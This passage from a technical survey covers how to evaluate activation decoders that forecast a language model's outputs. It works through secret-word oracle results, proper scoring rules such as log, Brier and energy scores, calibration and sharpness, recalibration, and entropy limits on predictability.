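The first number in each cell below is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bands. The second is the AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

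| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0.078 / 0.940 | 0.080 / 0.936 | 0.090 / 0.922 | 0.131 / 0.959 |
| Twenty samples, T = 1 | 0.057 / 0.829 | 0.147 / 0.851 | 0.177 / 0.724 | 0.134 / 0.887 |
| Answer probability | 0.255 / 0.840 | 0.131 / 0.835 | 0.037 / 0.666 | 0.151 / 0.905 |
| Label "very high" | 0.425 / 0.812 | 0.069 / 0.778 | 0.181 / 0.635 | 0.088 / 0.813 |
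| Stated number | 0.582 / 0.516 | 0.753 / 0.404 | 0.783 / 0.500 | 0.562 / 0.531 |

Torrielli and colleagues rank forced choice first, the stated number last and the other three methods in between. Forced choice has the highest AUROC on every oracle. It also identifies the word in more samples than greedy free text: 65% versus 41% on Qwen3-8B, 53% versus 23% on Qwen3.6-27B, 59% versus 22% on Gemma-2-9B, and 55% versus 43% on Gemma-3-27B.

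The method with the lowest calibration error in the table, 0.037, ranks answers rather poorly. An oracle that is right 22% of the time could get an even lower error by always reporting 22%. When each method is judged by the oracle on which its calibration error is highest, sampling with a tuned temperature was best, with an error of 0.117 compared with 0.131 for forced choice.

This is the oracle's sampling temperature, which is separate from the one at which a target model writes its stories. The best value ranged from 1.0 on Qwen3-8B to 2.0 on Qwen3.6-27B. Torrielli and colleagues choose it so that the average agreement between sampled answers matches the oracle's accuracy on a few words with known answers, and found that five words were enough. On Qwen3-8B, taking more samples reduced the error from 0.240 with three to 0.131 with five, 0.069 with ten and 0.057 with twenty. With three samples,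 even an answer that appears once gets a confidence of 33%.

Using labelled data to rescale the confidence can also reduce the error, but the improvement may not carry over to new cases. For answer probability on Qwen3-8B, a fitted curve cut the error from 0.258 to 0.018 when the training and test samples used the same words. When the curve was fitted on ten words and tested on the other ten, the error fell only from 0.172 to 0.128.

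The 6,000 samples contain only twenty secrets, and some were much easier to find than others. With sampled answers, the Qwen3-8B oracle found "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12%. The ranking of the scoring methods doesn't seem to depend on the choice of words, though. Torrielli and colleagues repeatedly resampled the words, messages and questions in their data, and forced choice had a higher AUROC than answer probability in at least 98% of the draws on every oracle. However, all four oracles were trained with the same recipe.

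#### Why forced choice wins

When the oracles answered freely and were wrong, 98% to 100% of their answers named none of the twenty words. The answers were typically "secret", "password", "yes" or empty. Forced choice found the right word in 32% to 48% of these cases. It still found the right word 23% to 30% of the time when none of twenty sampled answers named it.

Torrielli and colleagues explain this by competition between wordings. A decoder's probabilities for all possible strings must add up to 1, so every plausible string takes some probability from the correct one. Suppose an oracle gives "secret" 30%, "moon" 8% and the other nineteen candidates 2% between them, with the rest scattered over other strings. Its greedy answer is "secret", but forced choice among the twenty candidates gives "moon" 80%. Different ways of writing the same answer, such as "fox", "a fox" and "the fox", also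 split its probability, so the probability of any one of them understates the probability of the answer.

Part of the advantage comes from the list itself, which rules out answers that could not be right. A fair comparison of two decoders therefore requires using the same list for both.

#### Why stated numbers fail

The Gemma-2-9B oracle stated its confidence as "100" almost every time. On Qwen3.6-27B, stated confidence was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. In one example, where the secret was "blue", the oracle stated 100% confidence in both a correct answer and a wrong one, while sampling gave them probabilities of 75% and 10%.

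The oracles do carry some information about their own accuracy. When Torrielli and colleagues asked the same question but scored the five labels, the AUROC rose to between 0.635 and 0.813. The most likely label was still "very high" on nearly every sample, and the useful signal was in the probability of the other labels. Torrielli and colleagues think the oracles inherit this tendency from chat models, which tend to express high confidence whether or not they are right. None of the oracles was trained to state calibrated numbers, so a decoder with that training might do better.

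### A fixed secret and an open future

The secret word is fixed before the oracle answers. A 60% confidence in "moon" is the chance that the answer is right, and the other 40% is due entirely to information the oracle didn't extract. A better oracle could reach 100%. A 60% forecast that a story will include a fox is different, because the model may write about a fox on 60% of runs, in which case no decoder could improve on the forecast.

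In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) explored using agreement between sampled answers to measure uncertainty, and kept only answers whose agreement exceeded a threshold. This filtering makes sense for fixed facts, but for forecasts, a 75% threshold would discard a decoder's answers whenever the model's own continuations split 60/40, even if the decoder's probabilities were exactly right.

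Sampling many rollouts from one context can separate missing information (epistemic uncertainty) from the model's own randomness (aleatoric uncertainty). Suppose a decoder gives a 60% probability that a continuation includes a fox, and 178 of 200 rollouts include one. The true probability is then about 89%, with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The decoder's average loss on this context is 0.80 bits. Of this, 0.50 bits is the entropy of an 89/11 split, which no decoder could avoid, and 0.30 bits is the KL divergence, the extra loss from forecasting 60% instead of 89%.

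Two rollouts per context are enough to do something similar for a large group of contexts. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to predict pairs of independent responses to the same input, and let it see one response while it predicts the other. If the model already has the right probabilities, seeing the first response does not help. If it lacks information about the input, the first response supplies some. They measure this with

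V(z|h) = q(z|h) × [q(z | h, first response is z) − q(z|h)]

Suppose a decoder forecasts a fox with a probability of 60% for each of 1,000 contexts, but the true probability is 90% for half of them and 30% for the other half. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of all rollouts have a fox. If we sample two rollouts from each context, both have a fox in (0.9² + 0.3²)/2 = 45% of the pairs. Once the first rollout has a fox, the probability that the second does is therefore 0.45/0.6 = 75%, and V = 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.6) = 0.09. The square root of V is 0.3, which is the difference between the forecast and the true probability in every context.

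A yes/no outcome with a probability of 60% has a total variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Missing information accounts for 0.09 of this (V), and the model's randomness accounts for the other 0.15. V would be zero if every context had a 60% chance of a fox, and 0.24 if 60% of the contexts always led to a fox and the rest never did.

A researcher can estimate V for an existing decoder, without training it on pairs, by grouping contexts with similar forecasts and drawing two rollouts from each context. Within a group, the estimate is the share of pairs with two foxes minus the square of the share of foxes among all rollouts. Training several decoders and checking whether they agree is a poor substitute. In a test by Johnson and colleagues, an ensemble of models became confident while still missing a pattern in the data because all its members missed it.

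Johnson and colleagues tested their method on ambiguous images, synthetic text and navigation tasks, but not on activation decoders. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the approach from pairs to groups of k responses. Its main limitation is that it needs several independent labels per input. Ordinary datasets often lack these, but a language model can supply them by sampling. The data required grows with the number of outcomes to the power of k, so with four animals there are 16 possible pairs but 1,024 possible groups of five.

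Differences between contexts can also make a decoder look as if it forecasts individual runs. All rollouts from a prompt share the activation at its end, so a decoder that uses this activation to rank runs from different prompts can only do well by separating the prompts. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) instead takes activations after an AI agent's first, third, fifth and tenth turns, when runs of the same task have diverged. It calculates the AUROC within each task, so a probe that only recognised difficult tasks would score 0.5.

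### Predicting step by step or all at once

When the target is a sequence, such as the next sixteen tokens, its probability depends on what the decoder sees along the way. The decoder that Huang and colleagues trained predicts one token at a time. For the fifth token, it receives the encoded activations and the true first four tokens. By the chain rule of probability,

log q(y₁, …, y_T | h) = Σ_t log q(y_t | y_<t, h)

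so adding up the log-probabilities of the single tokens gives a valid log-probability for the whole text.

Arghal and colleagues built a decoder that predicts ten moves through a grid at once. It has a separate softmax for each move, and no move can depend on another except through the activations. The log-probability of a sequence is then

log q(y₁, …, y_T | h) = Σ_t log q_t(y_t | h)

Suppose a model continues a story with "red fox" 60% of the time and "wise owl" 40% of the time. A step-by-step decoder with the right probabilities has an average loss of 0.971 bits on the adjective and zero on the animal, because "red" always leads to "fox". An all-at-once decoder with the right probabilities for each word loses 0.971 bits on both, or 1.942 bits in total. It also gives "red owl" and "wise fox" a probability of 24% each, although the model never writes either. In general, the best possible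 all-at-once loss exceeds the best possible step-by-step loss whenever the steps depend on one another:

Σ_t H(Y_t | h) ≥ Σ_t H(Y_t | Y_<t, h) = H(Y₁, …, Y_T | h)

The step-by-step total measures how probable the decoder makes one exact text. Its loss on a late token measures how predictable that token is from the activation and all the true tokens before it. In the example, a decoder that ignored the activation would also have zero loss on the animal. The all-at-once loss on the animal measures how well the activation predicts it before the model has written the adjective. A low step-by-step loss on late tokens is therefore weak evidence that the activation contains information about text far ahead. A high all-at-once total may reflect only how closely the steps depend on one another.

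Arghal and colleagues chose the all-at-once design because a decoder that conditions on its own earlier moves can fill in later ones by continuing the sequence, even if the activations contain little information about them. They trained the decoder on 3,000 paths taken by GPT-OSS-20B and tested it on 300. Their best decoder predicted the first move correctly 66.5% of the time with activations from after the model's reasoning, and 41.5% with activations from before it. The earlier activations worked better for longer sequences, with the decoder getting all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases and all of the first seven in 3.8%.

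Random guessing would get all five moves right 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline, since paths often continue in the same direction. Exact matches are also a poor test of an all-at-once decoder. Suppose a model goes right then up 40% of the time, up then right 35%, and up twice 25%. Up is the most likely first move, at 60%, and the most likely second move, at 65%. A decoder with perfect probabilities for each move would therefore predict "up, up", the least likely of the three paths. Scoring the decoder's probabilities would avoid penalising it for this, at least if each move is scored separately.

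To forecast an outcome such as the animal in a story, a step-by-step decoder must generate its own continuations from the activation. A researcher then labels the continuations and counts the outcomes. If the decoder is given the true text instead, that text may already contain the outcome. A probe trained directly on the outcome avoids this problem because it predicts only one step.

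## Scoring the forecast: proper scoring rules, calibration and sharpness

A decoder's forecast assigns a probability to each outcome, and a researcher can compare it with the model's rollouts. Each rollout shows one outcome but not how likely it was, so the researcher needs a scoring rule, which turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Some rules that look sensible give the best score to a wrong forecast.

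### Matching one sampled text

Scoring a decoder by how often its answer matches a sampled continuation can penalize it for reproducing the true distribution. Suppose a model writes fox stories 60% of the time and owl stories 40% of the time. A decoder that always answers "fox" matches 60% of continuations. One that samples its answers from the true distribution matches only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, even though that distribution is all there is to learn about the outcome.

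More generally, a decoder that answers "fox" with probability q matches with probability 0.6q + 0.4(1−q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which increases with q and is highest at q = 1. Testing on more rollouts doesn't help, since it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss the same problem with the linear score, which is the probability a forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. Forecasters can raise their expected score by exaggerating the probability of the most likely outcomes.

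Giving the decoder several attempts replaces this bias with another. If it samples five answers and a match with any of them counts, the expected score is highest when q is 52.5%, because repeating "fox" wastes an attempt.

Accuracy measures only whether the outcome the forecast rated most likely occurred. Honest probabilities therefore score the same as exaggerated ones that favour the same outcome.

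### Proper scores

Let S(q, z) be the score of forecast q when outcome z occurs. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, but most recent work treats them as losses, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). With losses, lower is better. A score is proper if, for every true distribution p and every forecast q,

Σ p(z) S(p, z) ≤ Σ p(z) S(q, z)

A proper scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecast q achieves the best expected score only when q equals the true distribution p. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, and the match rate is not proper.

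The log score, S(q, z) = −log₂ q(z), is strictly proper. The proof takes two lines:

Σ p(z) S(q, z) − Σ p(z) S(p, z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ [q(z)/p(z)]

≥ −log₂ Σ p(z) [q(z)/p(z)] ≥ −log₂ 1 = 0

The second line uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. The two are equal only if q(z)/p(z) is the same for every outcome, which requires q = p because both sets of probabilities add up to 1.

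The Brier score adds up squared errors over the outcomes:

S(q, z) = Σⱼ (qⱼ − 1[j = z])²

where 1[j = z] is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. With two outcomes, both terms are equal, and most people keep only one of them, (q − y)², where y is 1 for a fox and 0 for an owl. If the true probability of a fox is p, the expected score is

p(1−p) + (q − p)²

The forecast affects only the second term, which is zero when q = p, so this score is also strictly proper. For the 60/40 story, the true probabilities score 0.24 on average, a 50/50 forecast scores 0.25, and a forecast of 99% for the fox scores 0.392.

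We can correct the match rate, which is how often the decoder's samples match the model's, by subtracting half the rate at which the decoder's samples match each other. The result is the Brier score, apart from its sign, its scale and a constant. The decoder with the true distribution gets 0.52 − 0.26 = 0.26, while the one that always answers "fox" gets 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10.

### Two contexts and four forecasts

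Suppose contexts A and B are equally common, and the model writes about a fox 90% of the time in A and 30% of the time in B. The table compares four decoders.

| Forecast of a fox in A and B | Accuracy | Log loss (bits) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 (the truth) | 80% | 0.675 | 0.150 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 80% | 0.717 | 0.160 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 80% | 1.340 | 0.196 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 (the base rate) | 60% | 0.971 | 0.240 |

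The first three decoders all favour the fox in A and the owl in B, so they have the same accuracy, but their log losses differ. The cautious decoder, which gives the fox a probability of 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B, comes within 0.042 bits of the best possible loss. The overconfident one, which gives 0.99 and 0.01, does worse than always forecasting the overall fox rate of 60%. Most of its loss comes from context B, where it gives the fox a probability of 1% but 30% of the stories have one. The loss on each of those stories is 6.64 bits.

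The Brier score ranks the overconfident decoder above the base rate. Both scores are strictly proper, so they rank the same forecast best, but they can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Bröcker (2008) notes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that theory alone can't settle such comparisons, since one forecaster's poor calibration may outweigh another's lack of information. For this reason, Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, recommend using several scores.

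### Splitting a score into three parts

Bröcker shows that the average of any strictly proper score splits into three parts. Group the contexts by forecast, and let π be the actual frequencies of the outcomes in each group. Then

average score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecast. Resolution measures how far the frequencies π differ from the base rate, and miscalibration measures how far the forecasts differ from π. For the cautious decoder's Brier score:

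- uncertainty = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- resolution = [(0.9 − 0.6)² + (0.3 − 0.6)²] / 2 = 0.09
- miscalibration = [(0.8 − 0.9)² + (0.4 − 0.3)²] / 2 = 0.01

The total is 0.24 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.16, as in the table. On the log score, the same decoder's total is 0.971 − 0.296 + 0.042 = 0.717 bits. The overconfident decoder has the same uncertainty and resolution, because it separates the two contexts equally well. Its miscalibration is 0.046 on the Brier score and 0.665 bits on the log score.

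*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared a reasoning model's stated confidence in its answers with the confidence given by a linear probe on its activations just before the answer. On one set of questions, Qwen3-14B was right 26.7% of the time, so a constant forecast of 26.7% would have a Brier score of about 0.196. The probe scored 0.097, while the stated confidence scored 0.455, far worse than the constant. Yet the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.812, so it contained a good deal of information about which answers were right. Its average gap from the actual accuracy was 0.529, which suggests that miscalibration was the main problem.

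Gneiting and Raftery emphasise that scores are only comparable if they come from the same contexts, because some situations are easier to predict than others. Meteorologists often rescale scores into a skill score, which is 0 for a reference forecast and 1 for an ideal one. The cautious decoder's skill over the base rate is 26% if the ideal forecaster knows each outcome in advance and so has zero loss, but 86% if the ideal is the best forecast anyone could make before sampling. Gneiting and Raftery also warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when built on proper scores. For the Brier score, the advantage of exaggerating becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

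### Sharpness subject to calibration

Calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes, while sharpness depends only on the forecasts. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

They use a simulation to show why calibration isn't enough. Each of its 10,000 rounds draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ. The "climatological" forecaster always gives the overall distribution of outcomes, which has variance 2. Two others know μ but distort their forecasts at random. A common check for calibration is to find the percentile of each forecast at which the outcome fell, since calibrated forecasts produce every percentile equally often. Judged by eye,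 all four forecasters passed. But the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals had an average width of 3.29, compared with 4.65 for the climatological forecaster. Its average log loss was also the lowest, at 1.41 nats compared with 1.52 to 1.75 for the other three (a nat is 1.44 bits).

Like the climatological forecaster, the base-rate decoder is calibrated but vague. A weak calibration test can also pass forecasts that are too sharp. For example, forecasts of 0.98 in A and 0.22 in B are both more extreme than the true probabilities, but their average of 0.60 matches the overall frequency, so they pass a test that compares only those two numbers.

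Calibration tests differ further when there are more than two outcomes. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, distinguish confidence calibration, which checks only the outcome the forecaster considers most likely, from distribution calibration, which checks all the probabilities together. Suppose a decoder forecasts 60% fox, 30% owl and 10% bear, and the true frequencies are 60%, 10% and 30%. It has perfect confidence calibration because its forecast for fox is correct, but it fails distribution calibration because it overstates the chance of owl and understates the chance of bear.

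In *Probabilistic Forecasting*, Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014) write that forecasters should maximise sharpness using the information available to them. A decoder that reads the activation at the end of a prompt has no information about the result of later sampling, so its forecast should be as spread out as the model's own outcomes.

In the two-context example, the model's outcomes have an average entropy of 0.675 bits. The cautious decoder's forecasts average 0.846 bits, so they are too vague. The overconfident decoder's forecasts average 0.081 bits, which is far too sharp.

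Entropy is one of several measures of sharpness. Variance is another, but it depends on how far apart the outcomes are, and animals have no natural order. Two forecasts with the same entropy can also have quite different shapes. Syrjänen (2025), in *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models*, proposes a measure for n outcomes that runs from 0, when all are equally likely, to 1, when one is certain:

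sharpness = Σⱼ [(2j − n − 1)/(n − 1)] p₍ⱼ₎

where p₍₁₎ to p₍ₙ₎ are the probabilities from smallest to largest. With four animals, a 50/50 split between two of them has an entropy of 1 bit. So, almost exactly, does a forecast of 81% for one animal with the rest shared equally among the other three. Syrjänen's measure gives them 0.67 and 0.75.

### Testing calibration one context at a time

Each day's weather happens only once, so a daily forecast can be checked against only one outcome. Gneiting and colleagues call the true distribution "hypothetical" in practice, and Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, likewise point out that an evaluator has only the forecast and the outcome. Meteorologists therefore pool all the days on which the forecast was, say, a 60% chance of rain, and count how often it rained. But a researcher can rerun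 a language model from the same context as many times as the budget allows.

Rerunning each context many times makes a much stronger test possible. In context A, 200 rollouts would produce about 180 fox stories, a rate of 90% with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. The cautious decoder's forecast of 80% is almost five standard errors below that. The base-rate decoder passes every pooled test, but testing each context separately reveals its errors of 30 points. A forecast that passes in every context must match the model's outcome distribution in each one, so it also has the right sharpness.

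Sampling noise complicates the test. If p̂ is the share of fox stories in R rollouts, the squared gap (q − p̂)² overstates the true squared error by p(1−p)/R on average. With eight rollouts from a 60/40 context, a perfect forecast appears to have a squared error of 0.03, which is three times the cautious decoder's real miscalibration. This version corrects the bias:

(q − p̂)² − p̂(1−p̂)/(R−1)

For a single context the result is noisy and may be negative, but its average over many contexts is a fair estimate. The correction matters in practice because the number of rollouts can be small. In one of the two collections in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, more than 80% of the partial texts have only eight.

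Some recent work uses reruns in this way. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) compared a probe's predicted rate of correct answers with the actual rate over rollouts, and found that the probe was reasonably well calibrated, with better calibration for larger models. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trained a forecaster to predict, from one observed run, how consistent the model would be across reruns of the same input. This method requires reruns only once, to label the training data.

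### Missing information or badly scaled probabilities

A decoder with a high loss may lack information about the outcome, or it may have the information but express it in badly scaled probabilities. Recalibration distinguishes these cases. The researcher leaves the decoder unchanged and fits a function g that converts its forecasts into better ones. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best possible g reduces the loss by exactly the miscalibration. The remaining loss is the refinement error, which equals uncertainty minus resolution. Bröcker proves that no other forecast computed from the decoder's output alone can score better than the recalibrated one.

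A common choice for g is temperature scaling, which multiplies the logarithms of all the probabilities by a single number β and applies a softmax:

g(q) = softmax(β log q)

This is the same operation as changing a language model's sampling temperature, with β = 1/T, but applied to the forecast, not to the rollouts. A β above 1 makes forecasts sharper and a β below 1 makes them vaguer. The method needs little data because it fits only one number. Isotonic regression is more flexible. For a yes/no outcome, it finds the best-fitting non-decreasing function from the original forecasts to the recalibrated ones.

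| Original forecast | Original loss (bits) | After temperature scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.717 | 0.678 | 0.675 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.340 | 0.722 | 0.675 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.971 |

The overconfident decoder had the highest loss, but its forecasts contain all the information needed. Isotonic regression corrects them by replacing 0.99 with 0.9 and 0.01 with 0.3. Temperature scaling can only move both forecasts towards 50% by the same amount, to 0.8 and 0.2, which leaves 0.047 bits of miscalibration that could be mistaken for missing information. No recalibration helps the base-rate decoder, which lacks 0.296 bits of information because it gives both contexts the same forecast.

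Even isotonic regression can miss information in the forecasts. A decoder that forecast 0.3 in A and 0.9 in B would separate the two contexts perfectly but rank them in the wrong order. Isotonic regression cannot reverse that order, so its best correction would be to forecast 0.6 for both.

The contexts used to fit g must be separate from those used to train the decoder and from the final test set. If a thousand test contexts each had a slightly different forecast, a flexible enough g fitted on them could map each forecast to the frequency seen in that context's rollouts, and any decoder would look perfectly informative. The test contexts also need to resemble the ones used to fit g. In the secret-word experiment by Torrielli and colleagues, a curve fitted on ten words was much less helpful on the other ten.

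Recalibration can also improve the choice of decoder. Berta and colleagues trained an image classifier and found that its miscalibration and its refinement error were lowest at different stages of training, so stopping when the total loss was lowest minimized neither. They recommend choosing the stage with the lowest loss after temperature scaling, and then recalibrating. The same reasoning applies to choosing among layers or types of probe. For example, comparing the attention and covariance probes in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* by their raw loss would hide that they differed mainly in calibration.

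### Rare outcomes

Suppose the outcome is a harmful behaviour that occurs in 1% of rollouts. One decoder forecasts 0.1% and another forecasts 10%, so each is off by a factor of ten. Their expected losses exceed the best possible by the following amounts:

| Forecast | Extra log loss (bits) | Extra Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.00008 |
| 10% | 0.103 | 0.0081 |

For a behaviour that occurs in 1% of continuations, a perfect forecast has a log loss of 0.081 bits and a Brier score of 0.0099. Underestimating the risk by a factor of ten raises the log loss by 25% and the Brier score by less than 1%. Overestimating it by a factor of ten raises the Brier score a hundred times as much as the underestimate does, and the log loss five times as much. The Brier score alone is therefore a poor measure for anyone who wants a warning of rare behaviour.

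The Brier and log scores differ in how much weight they give to different decisions. A user might intervene whenever the forecast exceeds a threshold t. As Gneiting and Raftery explain, a proper score for a yes/no outcome averages the losses from wrong decisions over all such thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally, while the log score weights them by 1/[t(1−t)], so the log score gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times as much weight as a threshold of 50%.

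Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, give a more extreme example with 100 possible outcomes, where one has a probability of 90.1% and the other 99 have 0.1% each. A forecast that puts 100% on the first outcome has an infinite expected log loss, but its expected Brier score is only 0.0099 worse than the true distribution's. They also note that the log score is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability of the outcome that occurred (this holds for three or more outcomes). It can therefore score a whole text, while the Brier score would need the probability of every text the decoder might have predicted. Shao and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the Brier score to each token separately.

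Clipping the forecasts, for example to between 0.1% and 99.9%, keeps the log loss below 10 bits even when a decoder forecasts zero. But it also gives forecasts of one in a thousand and one in a million the same score. If such small probabilities matter, it is better to mix a little of the base rate into every forecast and treat the mixing as part of the decoder.

The choice of score also affects what a forecaster learns. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, using five strictly proper scores as rewards in otherwise identical runs. Two of the scores, from the beta family, emphasise particular probabilities: low ones for Beta(2,8) and those near 50% for Beta(8,8). The researchers trained on 7,076 questions and tested on 965 others, of which 28.5% resolved to "yes". Forecasting 28.5% for every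 test question would give a Brier score of 0.204.

| Training reward | Log loss (nats) | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

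Log training gave the best log loss and calibration, and Brier training gave the best Brier score and ranking. The gap between the two is small, and Turtel and colleagues say that differences of this size depended on the random seed when they repeated both conditions with three seeds. A statistical model that separates random variation in the forecasts from useful information gave a more stable result. The log-trained forecaster had the least random variation, while the Brier-trained one had more useful information. Beta(8,8) did poorly because it puts most of its weight near 50%, which gives the forecaster little reason to get low probabilities right, and most of these questions call for low probabilities.

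Training on a score doesn't guarantee the best result on that score. Landsgesell and colleagues fine-tuned models that predict numerical columns in tables, and found that the models sometimes did best on one score when trained on another. Log loss is a sensible default for a probe trained on rollout counts, but researchers can train with several scores and compare the results on separate data.

### Decoders that write text

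If the outcomes form a fixed list, a researcher can label a text decoder's samples, turn the labels into probabilities and use the log or Brier score. If no list seems adequate, an alternative is to convert each text into an embedding, a vector from a separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together. Let X and X′ be the embeddings of two independent samples from the decoder, and y the embedding of one rollout. The energy score is

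ES = E‖X − y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β

where β is between 0 and 2, and usually 1. The first term is the average distance from the decoder's texts to the model's text. The second gives credit for variety. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) explains the need for both: the first term alone is lowest for a forecast that collapses to a single point. In practice, the decoder generates m texts, and the researcher averages the distances over them. The average for the second term should leave out the distance from each text to itself, which is always zero. With five texts, including it would make the decoder look 20% less varied than it is.

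Suppose all fox stories have an embedding of 0 and all owl stories an embedding of 1. As before, the model writes about a fox 60% of the time. A third kind of story, which the model never writes, features both animals and has an embedding of 0.4. With β = 1, the expected scores are as follows.

| Decoder | Average distance | Credit for variety | Energy score | Squared distance from the decoder's mean |
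|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% fox, 40% owl | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Always fox | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Always both animals | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Average distance alone, like the match rate, favours the decoder that always writes about a fox. The energy score correctly favours the first decoder. In this simple case, the first two decoders' energy scores equal their Brier scores.

The last column gives the energy score with β = 2, which reduces to the squared distance between y and the mean of the decoder's embeddings. It can't distinguish a decoder with the right distribution from one that always writes the story with both animals, which the model would never produce, because both have a mean of 0.4. Pic and colleagues list squared error as proper but not strictly proper for this reason. Averaging the squared distances of individual samples is worse because it is improper.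 The true distribution would score 0.48, while the story with both animals would get a better score of 0.24.

Cosine similarity has the same problem, because for vectors of length 1, squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine similarity. The average similarity between decoded and real texts therefore favours a single typical text over a realistic variety. This measure has been used to evaluate the paragraph decoder ParaScopes.

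The energy score belongs to a larger family, the kernel scores, which replace ‖X − y‖^β with another measure of dissimilarity ρ:

S = E ρ(X, y) − ½ E ρ(X, X′)

Gneiting and Raftery prove that this score is proper whenever ρ is continuous, non-negative and negative definite. Negative definite means that Σᵢⱼ aᵢaⱼρ(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ 0 for any points xᵢ and any weights aᵢ that sum to zero. One example is ρ(x, y) = 1 − exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), where σ sets the distance at which two texts begin to count as different. These scores need only samples, so they also work when the output's probability cannot be computed. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses this property to train a language model that predicts vectors instead of tokens.

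For a number such as response length, the energy score with β = 1 is called the continuous ranked probability score. It is in the same units as the outcome and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number, so point forecasts and distributions can be compared directly. Suppose a prompt leads to a 10-token answer half the time and a 500-token answer the other half. Any single guess from 10 to 500 has an average error of 245 tokens, while a forecast of 50% for each length scores 122.5.

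Pic and colleagues prove that a proper score remains proper when the forecast and the outcome are both transformed, for example by an embedding, but it is only certain to remain strictly proper if the transformation never merges two different outcomes. If an embedding places fox and owl stories very close together, a score computed on it will hardly penalise a decoder for confusing them. They also cite studies in which the energy score was more sensitive to errors in the mean than to errors in the spread, and became less discriminating as the number of dimensions grew. Text embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions or more. It therefore makes sense to report the energy score alongside a log or Brier score for the outcomes that matter most.

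Other decoders describe the continuation instead of writing it out, for example "The story will probably be about a fox." Band and colleagues' method for scoring long texts would also suit these descriptions. A reader, either a person or another language model, uses the text to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a question, and the log score measures how good those probabilities are. The score depends on the reader as well as the text. Because foxes are common in children's stories, a reader might give a fox 60% without any description, so the decoder should get credit only for how much its description improves the same reader's score.

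## How much of the future can be predicted: entropy limits

In the two-context example, the cautious decoder had a log loss of 0.717 bits, of which 0.675 bits came from the model's own sampling and could not have been avoided by any decoder. This unavoidable part is the entropy limit, H(Z|c). It varies so much between outcomes and sets of prompts that a log loss means little without an estimate of the limit.

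### Why no decoder can beat the limit

Among all the contexts that produce the same activation h, the outcomes follow some distribution p(Z|h). A decoder that forecasts q(Z|h) pays the entropy of that distribution plus a KL divergence:

E[−log₂ q(Z|h)] = H(Z|h) + E D(p(Z|h) ‖ q(Z|h))

The model computes h from c, so anyone who knows c can work out h, and H(Z|c, h) = H(Z|c). Knowing only h therefore costs

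H(Z|h) − H(Z|c) = I(Z;c|h) = E D(p(Z|c) ‖ p(Z|h))

KL divergences are never negative, which gives the chain

E[−log₂ q(Z|h)] ≥ H(Z|h) ≥ H(Z|c)

The right-hand inequality is a case of the data processing inequality. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state it as the rule that no function of X can have more mutual information with Y than X has. Bröcker proves a version for every strictly proper score: if one forecast is a function of another, it cannot have more resolution. Adding the two gaps gives

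E[−log₂ q(Z|h)] = H(Z|c) + E D(p(Z|c) ‖ q(Z|h))

so the loss is the entropy limit plus the average KL divergence from the true outcome distribution to the forecast.

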